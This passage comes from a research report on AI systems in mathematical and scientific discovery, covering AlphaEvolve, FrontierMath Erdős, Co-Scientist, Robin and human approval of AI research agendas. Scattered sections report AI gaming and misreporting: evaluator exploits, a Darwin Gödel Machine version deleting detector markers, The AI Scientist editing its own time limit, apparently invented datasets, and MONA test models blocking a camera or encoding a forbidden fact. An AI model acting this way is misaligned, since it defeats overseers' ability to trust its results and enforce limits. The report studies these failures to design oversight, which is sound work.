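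A larger study addressed part of that complaint. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. On average, setting up a problem took at most a few hours. The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle is the time it takes to find the right combination of standard ideas. They don't recommend it for problems that need deep new insight.

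Their study also shows how much people contribute besides the evaluator. One problem is to find the smallest Nikodym set, a set of points with a certain property, in a *q* × *q* grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* of the *q*² points. When the researchers told it that a set could leave out about *q*^1.5 points, without saying how to build one, it immediately found sets that left out about that many. For *q* around 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is a million points left out instead of about 92,000. Users who were experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts.

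Other users have needed far longer than a few hours to state a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months refining their goals and scoring functions, because they noticed some constraints only once the search was producing results. Georgiev and colleagues probably needed less time because they took their problems from the mathematical literature and could restate most of them as improving a bound.

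Later systems have kept this arrangement. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, and a programmer still supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

### Loose evaluators

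A search of this kind finds mistakes in its evaluator as readily as it finds solutions. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators allowed it by checking only a sample of the infinitely many points where a condition had to hold. For instance, if a function must never drop below zero and the evaluator checks 1,000 evenly spaced points, a program can score well with a function that drops below zero between them. Other evaluators allowed it by relying on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

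The same could happen in the packing example. If the evaluator counted bins but didn't check that every item was in one, a rule that packed nothing would use no bins and get a perfect score.

The loop can find a loophole without understanding the evaluator, because the model may write a faulty program by accident and the system will keep it for its high score. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, many agents reasoned explicitly about how the scorer worked and then searched for it on another company's computers. The worst AlphaEvolve's programs can do is return a bad answer, which a mathematician can inspect before fixing the evaluator.

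A correct evaluator can also be unhelpful. One of the 67 problems concerns cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the touching cylinders would be accurate, but nearly all small changes to an arrangement leave the count the same, so the count doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better. People therefore have to design an evaluator that is strict enough to prevent cheating and gradual enough to guide the search.

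### Self-direction with little agency

Once started, AlphaEvolve picks the programs to build on, writes the next candidate and uses the score to decide what to keep. In the terms of the battery laboratory's component table, it allocates experiments and has a memory. But people define success by fixing the evaluator, limit the system's scope by fixing the block of code it may edit, and determine when the search ends by setting the budget.

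Davis says that AlphaEvolve is "in no sense an agent" and compares it to a desk calculator. For him an agent is something that acts, and he counts a thermostat as one because it turns a furnace on and off. The answer is less clear under the accounts of agency that the battery laboratory tested. A search that keeps high-scoring programs is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense. It also seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test, which is whether a system responds to changed consequences. If someone reversed the evaluator so that wasted bins raised the score, the search would evolve wasteful rules. By that test the whole loop could reasonably be called an agent, much as a training process could.

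The search has little agency, mainly because it can only run short programs on computers that people have provided. Its agency is also limited because its memory holds programs and scores, while its aim is set in the evaluator, which it can't edit. Staff can change the aim by changing one file, and nothing in its memory will counteract the change.

One of the four premises of the argument about resource-seeking clearly fails here, because the search doesn't plan ahead. It scores each program by its own result and gives no credit for improving later rounds, so a program that somehow secured extra computers for next week would have no advantage over other programs today. More computing power would help, though, and the goal may well be open-ended, because nobody knows the size of the largest cap set in eight dimensions.

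Longer runs usually find better solutions, so the search would keep a program that gave itself extra time. The program therefore must not be able to change its time limit, as the AI Scientist did when it doubled its two-hour limit by editing its settings.

### Changing one feature at a time

If the system could also write its own evaluator, the easiest way to raise its score would be to make the test easier, so a rising score would no longer be evidence of progress. People who control the evaluator can fix a loophole and run the search again, but a system in control could undo the fix or not count the loophole as one. AlphaEvolve has taken small steps in this direction. Users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, and can let the system write some of its own instructions, but they still provide the main score. SAGA's autopilot mode goes much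 further, because people don't review its objectives.

A system could also pick its own problems while the evaluator stays fixed. Mathematics allows this because a proof checker works on any precise statement. The checker would still reject false proofs, but the system might prove irrelevant results, because there are endless true statements that nobody needs. It could work out the best packing rule for bins of 11 units, then 12, then 13, so picking the problem adds little agency by itself. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using AlphaEvolve to sort large classes of problems by how hard they are for it, and using the results to guide research. This would be useful, but it could also pull mathematicians towards whatever the tool does well, as AI tools seem to have pulled other scientists towards topics with plentiful data.

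The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of its versions, picks one, has it propose a change to itself, and tests the result on programming tasks that people chose. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements came from changes to the agent's tools and working methods, while its language model stayed the same.

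A packing rule is useful only for packing, but an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at writing its successor. The search therefore begins to favour an ability that helps in later rounds, as buying equipment did for the battery laboratory, and the missing premise starts to hold. People can also no longer see what has changed by reading one short function.

The definition of success stays fixed only if the agent can't edit any part of the scoring. The Darwin Gödel Machine was once asked to reduce its false claims to have used tools. The detector checked the log for special markers, and one version got a perfect score by removing them.

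AlphaEvolve has had a milder effect on itself. On a task set by people, it found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Davis puts the saving in training time at 1 per cent.

Finally, the search could run without a budget. This alone would hardly make it more of an agent, since it would go on using the computers it has and couldn't get any others. The main problem is that nobody could say when the search had failed. A cap-set search that has found nothing new after a month might find something in the next hour, so it can be judged a failure only against a limit set beforehand. An unlimited budget would be more serious for a system that could also plan ahead, because the system would never get near the end of its budget, where investment stops being worthwhile.

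### Open problems in 2026

Gradual scoring like FunSearch's doesn't suit the many mathematical problems that require a general proof. For these, a proof assistant can serve as the fixed evaluator. Lean, the most widely used in this work, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check step by step.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, built in Lean from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system must prove or disprove each one without help. Every model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of 300 dollars of computing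 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The budget was hard to enforce because Astra's prices weren't public. The researchers metered its spending at the prices of a cheaper model and accidentally gave it nearly twice the intended allowance. It solved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405, but they excluded that result from the score. The agent had also paced its work by a display that overstated its remaining budget.

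Further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, brought its total to 5 solved conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing cost of all the attempts at over 220,000 dollars, compared with roughly 20,000 for the benchmark run. The cost per solution was about 10,000 dollars in the benchmark run and 44,000 overall, although some of the extra money went on solving the same conjectures again. The researchers completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without solving any of them.

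Those failures are as informative as the successes, because companies seldom publish their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from evaluating its models on open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection", which OpenAI's staff evidently made, so a reader can't work out a success rate from them.

The benchmark's checker is much stricter than the numerical evaluators that AlphaEvolve's programs exploited. The agent works on a computer with no network connection, and only the text of its proof leaves that computer. A separate machine checks that the proof establishes exactly the right statement, doesn't redefine any terms, and doesn't assume the result. By contrast, another Epoch benchmark uses custom programs to check answers, and in July 2026 its maintainers removed two problems because those programs couldn't reliably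 recognise correct solutions.

Under strict checking, a model could find a correct argument and still fail the benchmark because the argument is hard to formalize. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about unit distances. The written proof took up 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

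Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had translated for the benchmark. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that OpenAI's August results also needed a mathematician to confirm that each statement matched the open problem and to judge whether the result mattered. It also recalls that an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

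In October 2026, OpenAI published a far larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in this release. Mathematicians had posed at least those conjectures, and Bloom had singled them out two months earlier. Epoch AI links to OpenAI's proofs but doesn't say whether staff or the model chose which problems to attempt.

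Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which anyone can run through the checker. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to check those by reading them. A Lean proof is valid regardless of who picked the problem, but if people picked the problems, solving them isn't evidence that the model has good judgement about what to study. Adamczewski and Bloom write that their benchmark measures the ability "to solve problems, not to find them", and cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

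### Where quick checking ends

These methods depend on answers that are easy to check. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof assistant either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. They accept that this makes autonomous discovery more tractable in mathematics, and direct their criticism at the natural sciences, where trying to make a new material can take months and the result needs interpretation. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast with medicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope.

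At 100 synthesis runs a quarter, the battery laboratory would need 2,500 years to test a million candidates, the number FunSearch tested. It would need 10 years to test 4,000, a plausible number for AlphaEvolve.

The laboratory could run the search on many computers at once by scoring compounds with a quantum-mechanical calculation of stability instead of making them in the furnace. But the calculation is only a proxy for stability, so it is a loose evaluator like the ones AlphaEvolve's programs exploited. A search through thousands of compounds would favour those whose stability the calculation overestimates as well as those that really are stable. A mathematician can repair a loose evaluator by checking more points, but the laboratory can tell the two groups apart only by making the compounds, which uses up the synthesis runs that the calculation was meant to save.

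## Designs in which AI proposes and humans approve

In a propose-and-approve arrangement, an AI system drafts hypotheses, experiments or whole research agendas, and people decide which are worth the laboratory's time. People can make these decisions even when no program can score an answer quickly. How much they decide varies between systems. With some, scientists pick every drug that goes into a dish, while with others they only check that a planned experiment is safe.

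### What people decide in each design

Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating and ranking hypotheses, leaves the most decisions to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, ideas or criticism along the way. Software agents propose, criticise and rewrite hypotheses. A language model then compares the hypotheses in pairs, and each gets an Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with every win.

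In one test, the researchers limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and gave oncologists its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. The oncologists chose five, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells. It acted on one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected the non-leukaemia control cells, but two of the other three types were less sensitive than the control cells.

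We can't tell from these results how good the ranking is, because Gottweis and colleagues tested only drugs that both the tournament and the experts favoured. A drug from the bottom of the list might have done as well. The Elo ratings can't show how good the ranking is either, because they come from the system's own judge. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) also describes Co-Scientist as a search guided by an internal judge, with laboratory validation outside it. In a small trial on 11 research goals, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but a random order would have given 2.5.

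Robin, from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, does more of the reasoning between experiments. In the study reported in *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed 10 possible mechanisms and settled on helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It then ranked 30 existing drugs. Scientists tested the top five, and Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed new candidates. Ten more tests led to ripasudil, a drug approved in Japan for glaucoma.

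People did all the bench work, replaced one material Robin suggested with one that was easier to get, and decided when a candidate was good enough to stop searching. The first version of Robin was an agent that chose which tools to use, but it nearly always used them in the same order, so the developers rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. This suggests Robin needed little autonomy to be useful.

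At the travel company Trip.com, people make fewer of the routine decisions. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a system there that improves the software for ranking search results. Language models from three companies vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change. A person sets the goals, sometimes redirects the work, and breaks ties, which arise in only a small fraction of votes.

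People decide even less in the yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), stresses the "minimal human intervention" there. According to *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the software combined about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast with measurements of its chemistry to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. One was that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium. The experiments covered five of the amino acids.

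According to the published paper, the software took the hypothesis with the highest statistical weight for each amino acid and chose a control, and language models planned the experiment. People defined the scope in advance, prepared solutions, carried some plates between machines, and reviewed every plan for safety. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a larger human role, reporting that researchers selected these hypotheses.

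Two of the first seven hypotheses correctly predicted the effect on the yeast's resistance, three predicted the opposite of what happened, and tests of the other two showed no clear effect. The software then used data from an experiment with formic acid to suggest a new compound, aminoadipate, which partly protected the yeast. Ross King, the senior researcher, told The Brighter Side of News that people remain essential for defining research priorities. But he and his colleagues list safety review, the only point at which a person approves each experiment, among the manual steps that software could eventually take over.

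A laboratory could also approve a whole agenda at once. In the battery laboratory, the system might propose 70 runs on the interface and 30 on conductivity, and staff would approve that plan for 90 days. The system would choose each run within those limits. After 90 days, unused runs would return to the laboratory, and the system would need a new approval to continue.

| Design | People decide | Software decides |
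|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | The goal, and which top-ranked ideas to test | Which ideas reach the top |
| Robin | The disease, which top-ranked drugs to test, and when to stop | The mechanism, the ranking and the follow-up experiments |
| Trip.com's system | The goal and the tied votes | Most ideas, and whether to keep each change |
| Chalmers yeast laboratory | The scope, and whether each plan is safe | The hypotheses, controls and plans |
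| Approved agenda | The questions, budget and end date, once per term | Every run within those limits |

### The idea behind approval

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in his 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*. He imagined an agent that takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after long thought, instead of pursuing a goal such as "raise conductivity". Such an agent has no reason to order 100 extra runs in secret, because the overseer would rate that badly. Since the objective now gives weight to human permission, premise 4 of the argument about resources fails.

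Christiano's agent acts on predicted approval, so nobody has to read every proposal. Robin ranks drug hypotheses in a somewhat similar way. Experts compared pairs of hypotheses, and a language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge that ranked the candidates. Christiano's agent can only be as good as the overseer's considered judgement and its own estimate of that judgement. Christiano suggested that the agent itself could help the overseer, starting with a weak agent and building up, but this works only if the help is honest.

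Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a related idea into a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with whatever reward eventually follows, so a system can learn a plan whose early steps look harmless but set up a later exploit. MONA credits each step only for its immediate result and for the overseer's judgement of how promising it is. Because only the overseer's judgement accounts for later consequences, the system learns nothing from later rewards that the overseer didn't foresee.

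The method was tested in three simplified settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded if the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it, but was not supposed to use a sensitive fact about the applicant. Ordinary training led it to pass that fact on in disguised form through the summary. In the third, a simulated agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes.

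In all three settings, the systems trained with MONA avoided the exploit. They earned less of the reward measured in training than the ordinary systems did, but their behavior was closer to what the designers had wanted. These tests can't show what would be lost by using MONA in research, where an unforeseen plan is sometimes the discovery, because the designers had built them so that the unforeseen plan was the bad one.

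Suppose run 63 gives the battery laboratory a strange reading. Following it up takes 10 runs, which would yield 10 units of progress if used elsewhere. Such follow-ups bring 100 extra units one time in five, or 20 on average, so ordinary training would eventually teach the system to pursue them. If the overseer thinks they succeed only one time in 20, the overseer would expect only 5 units from them, and MONA would teach the system to ignore them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA may be less capable than one that learns from final results.

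The protection also depends on the overseer rating each step before its results are known. If staff wait for the results and give higher ratings to steps that happened to turn out well, the rating depends on the outcome, and the AI again has an incentive to engineer it. MONA also does not prevent a proposal from winning approval by misleading the overseer, because that happens within a single step.

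### How much one person can read

If an AI system produces 1,000 proposals a month and judging each one properly takes two hours, a reviewer who works 160 hours a month and does nothing else can judge 80 of them, or 8 per cent. The laboratory would need 13 such reviewers to judge them all.

| Reviewers | Time per proposal | Read each month | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 80 | 920 |
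| 5 | 2 hours | 400 | 600 |
| 13 | 2 hours | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 320 | 680 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 960 | 40 |

A single reviewer will normally read the 80 proposals that the machine ranks highest. If the machine generates 1,000 proposals and the laboratory can afford 20, the ranking cuts the list by a factor of 12.5 and the reviewer cuts it by a factor of four. The reviewer can refuse any proposal, but the ranking has already decided most of the agenda. A reviewer who spent only ten minutes on each proposal could read enough of them to make the larger cut, but ten minutes is hardly enough to judge a summary.

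Asking the system for only 80 proposals doesn't solve the problem, because it will still have dropped other ideas and nobody can see which. With the long list, staff can inspect what the ranking rejected.

The Chalmers laboratory already has this problem. Reading its 1,933 hypotheses at two hours each would take one person two years, so the laboratory used a statistical weight to choose among them. The weight measures how strongly a pattern in the data is associated with the level of an amino acid, not how much biologists would gain from knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that scaling up will require stricter selection, to get the most information from each run. That would improve the ranking, but the ranking would have just as much influence over which hypotheses are chosen.

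Ghareeb and colleagues found that, on average, 7.25 of an AI judge's top 10 hypotheses were also in the experts' top 10, more than twice the overlap expected by chance. Scientists who read only the judge's top 10 would still have missed nearly three of the experts' top choices. Part of the agreement arises because the judge's instructions came from experts' choices.

Experts are an unreliable standard too. When the researchers showed them the same pair of hypotheses again, they made the same choice only 61 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. The judge made the same choice 88 per cent of the time. Consistency is useful for a ranking, but a consistent judge with a blind spot will miss the same kind of proposal every month.

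### How approval fails, and what might help

A reviewer who has read 60 sound proposals will probably read the next one less carefully. The signs of routine approval are an approval rate close to 100 per cent, reading times too short for the length of the proposals, and written reasons that repeat the system's summary. But a high approval rate could also mean that the proposals are good.

Staff can tell whether a reviewer is catching flaws or approving almost everything by planting proposals with a known fatal flaw, such as a recipe that exposes a sulfide to moist air. If they plant four a month, a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of everything will pass all four about 81 per cent of the time, while one who spots half of such flaws will pass all four about 6 per cent of the time. Planted flaws have already exposed failures in AI research systems. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI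 Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues added noise to a dataset to make perfect accuracy impossible, but The AI Scientist-v2 still sometimes reported 100 per cent accuracy.

People can't approve a research question that the AI leaves off its list of proposals. Such omissions are hard to notice because each item on the list may be sensible. Staff can look for them by checking whether the proposals cluster in one family of materials, or by writing down their own questions before opening the list and seeing how many appear on it.

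Some gaps come from decisions people made long before. The Chalmers researchers built their search for patterns around the 25 genes with the most recorded effects, and considered only things their laboratory could measure or change. When the software ranked compounds that might explain resistance to formic acid, it tested the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock. Other gaps come from the literature the models use. In a commentary summarised by Clinical Laboratory International, the computational biologist Olivier Elemento observes that the validated hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin largely recombine published facts.

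Random audits of rejected proposals would catch good ideas that the system ranked too low, though not ideas it never proposed. The reviewer could spend 70 of the 80 monthly readings on the top of the list and draw the other 10 at random from the rest. If 5 per cent of the rejected proposals are as good as those the laboratory approves, the audit has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one in a month and a 95 per cent chance within six months. The laboratory should also run a few of the rejected experiments, because reviewers may miss the same errors that are in the ranking. Neither Gottweis and colleagues nor Ghareeb and colleagues report comparing rejected with approved candidates in this way for their drug rankings, so the case for audits still rests mainly on calculation.

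Another remedy is to use several independent rankers, but independence is hard to achieve. At Trip.com, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted, but Wu and Hsieh did not compare the vote with a single model's choices. In the hivemind experiment, ideas from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as ideas from a single model, so the models' rankings may well agree for the same bad reasons. The models may also all be too generous, since the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes that language models often score research outputs more highly than people do.

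A laboratory would probably do better to combine different kinds of rankers, such as a language model, a statistical weight like the one at Chalmers, and a specialist from a rival laboratory. It could then read the proposals on which the rankers disagree most. Scientist AI, if somebody builds it, could be a useful source of proposals because it would have no stake in which ones people chose.

Reviewers usually judge a proposal from the system's account of earlier results. Shah's team found that The AI Scientist-v2 and another system sometimes appeared to invent a dataset, analyze it, and report that they had used the original data. A reviewer who saw only the report could not have known that the data was invented, and would have had what looked like a good reason to approve the next experiment.

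Honest systems can also mislead people. Ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis, but only 1.75-fold in a scientist's analysis of the same experiment. The drug appears to work by either estimate, but a laboratory that can fund only two of ten promising drugs might choose differently depending on which estimate it saw.

Repeating the analysis from the raw data reveals this failure, so reviewers need more than the write-up. Shah proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and code of AI research, and his team wrote an algorithm that flags problems such as selective reporting. Wu and Hsieh now consider code audits essential because their system occasionally raised its score with faulty code, once by quietly making the model larger. They could check the code because the system kept readable notes on each version. Such audits take time, so each person can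 read fewer proposals.

Some agendas are too technical for their reviewers to judge. Suppose an AI system for battery research proposes 40 runs to test an idea in quantum chemistry that no one on the staff understands. The staff may approve the runs because they can't find anything wrong with them. Signs of this problem include reviewers failing to ask questions, or two reviewers approving the same agenda but describing its purpose differently.

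Staff could ask the AI for a prediction they can check without understanding the theory, such as "these samples will conduct at least twice as well as the control by day 60". The Chalmers hypotheses have this form. A person who knows little about yeast metabolism can still see that two of seven predicted the effect correctly, and can treat the next seven with caution. But the requirement favours simple ideas. Brunnsåker and colleagues call their hypotheses simple, and report that the language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong when a hypothesis combined several conditions.

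Staff can safely use a system's record of predictions to decide how much to trust it. Using the record as a reward in training is riskier, because the system would get credit for outcomes, as it does without MONA, and could learn to propose whatever is easiest to predict.

Caps on budget and duration limit the damage when staff misjudge an agenda. With a 20-run cap, a bad idea takes up at most a fifth of a quarter. Evidence from other systems shows that the cap has to be outside the agent's control and that usage has to be measured correctly. The AI Scientist could edit its own time limit, and Epoch AI's researchers controlled GPT-6 Astra's budget but measured its spending incorrectly.

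Approvals that are each reasonable can add up to a research programme that nobody chose. Suppose the system proposes a series of eight-run studies of garnets, each a sensible follow-up to the last, and different members of staff approve 12 of them in a quarter. Together they take 96 of the laboratory's 100 runs, although nobody compared garnets with sulfides. No single approval was a mistake, so the failure shows only in a running total of runs by topic.

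A cap of perhaps 40 runs a quarter on each topic forces somebody to make that comparison before the programme goes further. Requiring fresh approval at each renewal does the same for longer programmes. The default matters because a busy reviewer can renew an agenda by doing nothing if it continues until somebody objects, whereas an agenda that expires needs a person to argue for it again. Reviewers should see the whole programme at that point, as well as what the laboratory could do instead, and preferably at least one of them should have approved none of the earlier steps.

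The Howard Hughes Medical Institute ended a sizeable minority of its appointments at each review, which is some evidence that people can run such reviews without rubber-stamping them. But its scientists had about five years between reviews, and a 90-day expiry would give the battery system much less time. A good but difficult line of work might not have succeeded after only about 100 runs, so staff who renew only what has already worked would approve the safest agendas. They can avoid this by renewing on the quality of the plan and the honesty of its reporting, but they would then be judging write-ups again.

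## What it costs to keep humans as problem-setters

Reviewing agendas takes people's time, and a laboratory whose software can analyse a dataset in minutes may spend much of the year waiting for somebody to decide what to study next. This delay is easier to measure than the other two drawbacks of human problem-setting. People may not think of the most valuable question, and if machines become better than people at choosing questions, leaving the choice to people will on average mean studying worse ones. On the other hand, people seem to choose better at present, somebody can be held responsible for the choice, and a person who checks on the work can notice early that it is going in a bad direction.

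### How much time human decisions take

Computer designers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a system gains when only part of its work gets faster. If problem-setting takes up a share *h* of a project's time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If problem-setting originally takes 5 per cent of a project's time and the rest becomes 100 times faster, the whole project runs 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17, times faster. A project that used to take 100 days then takes about six, and people spend five of them deciding what to study. If problem-setting originally takes only 1 per cent of the time, the project runs about 50 times faster.

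Research as a whole is nowhere near 100 times faster yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much AI raises productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's documentation for one of its 2026 models gives a self-reported figure of roughly 4 times. If the human part took 5 per cent of a project's original time and the rest ran 4 times faster, the whole project would run about 3.5 times faster. Removing people from problem-setting would then speed it up by a further 15 per cent or so, compared with nearly sixfold if the rest ran 100 times faster. The delay from waiting for people is therefore small today, but would matter more as everything else sped up.

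The formula requires the share of calendar time, which can be much larger than the share of working time. A lab head might need one day to choose a question but take two weeks to get round to it. Overlap reduces the calendar share, because the head can choose the next project while the software works on the current one, provided the choice doesn't depend on the current result.

Physical experiments make the human share matter much less. Suppose a 100-day project in the battery laboratory consists of 5 days of problem-setting, 30 days of synthesis and measurement that cannot be sped up, and 65 days of reading, coding, analysis and writing. If a machine does the last part 100 times faster, the project takes 5 + 30 + 0.65 days, or about 36, which is only 2.8 times faster. If the machine also sets the problem 100 times faster, the project takes about 31 days. Human problem-setting takes up 14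 per cent of the 36-day project, compared with 84 per cent of the accelerated project without experiments.

### Measurements from software and AI development

The best measurements concern a related task, checking what AI has produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging.

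The company roughly reached the target. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth was company-wide. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attributed a roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the delay, because developers may have used AI for different kinds of change.

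The queue would probably have been longer if people had kept reviewing as before. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company therefore avoided much of the delay by giving up some human oversight.

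It isn't clear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that this measure doesn't capture defects or code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it placed no spending limits on AI tools.

Open-source code shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people.

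Less thorough review weakens the accountability that human approval is supposed to provide. If a reviewer approves a change without comment, the company knows whom to ask about it, but that person may not know what the change does. Bisht and colleagues expect that whoever created an AI scientist will be responsible for its results, at least initially. That rule would work even if a machine had picked the question. But a person who picked the question can also explain why it was worth the money, which the company that built the system usually can't.

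*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model of that name, comes closer to measuring problem-setting. It analyses 769 task records from 56 people who built the model with the help of AI agents. People made the final choice in 93.4 per cent of decisions about goals or scope. An agent proposed the option that a person selected in 55.4 per cent of decisions about methods, but in only 16.9 per cent of decisions about goals.

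These records don't show how long the decisions took. The closest substitute is the number of actions agents took per human instruction. Among 22 participants, the median rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks, while people still made nearly all the final choices.

People also spent time rescuing tasks. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76 per cent moved forward because a person intervened, and in 23 per cent the agent recovered by itself. People mostly supplied missing context or diagnosed the problem, and they took over the work in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. *Atria Dawn* also cites OpenAI's finding that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

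Some of the tasks might have failed without these interventions, so the interventions shouldn't all be counted as delays. Nobody tested whether the agents would have recovered if people had left them alone for longer. Participants also described the difficulties from memory and were assessing work on their own product.

An experiment at Trip.com gives a rough idea of which human decisions slow the work down. In it, three language models vote on changes to a search-ranking system. Wu and Hsieh report that people took about a month to design an improvement worth 0.118 points on the company's accuracy measure, and that the AI loop then added 0.083 points in about a week. They say the loop removed the bottleneck, which was people reading each result and choosing the next experiment. People still set the goal, so the time saved came from handing over the small decisions between experiments.

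To achieve this saving, the AI loop used about 1,650 hours of processor time, compared with about 150 for the human stage, and it gained roughly a sixteenth as much per processor hour. Human judgement may have saved computing power by ruling out poor experiments in advance. But this is one uncontrolled comparison. The human month included building infrastructure that the loop then used, and later improvements are often harder to find than earlier ones.

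### What a person might notice partway through

A good question doesn't guarantee good research, even when experts choose it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the six-day test in which agents worked on the questions from two unpublished papers and gave up their ambitious targets within a day.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers who had written the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

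There were only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. A repeat of one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so the weakness probably wasn't specific to the first model.

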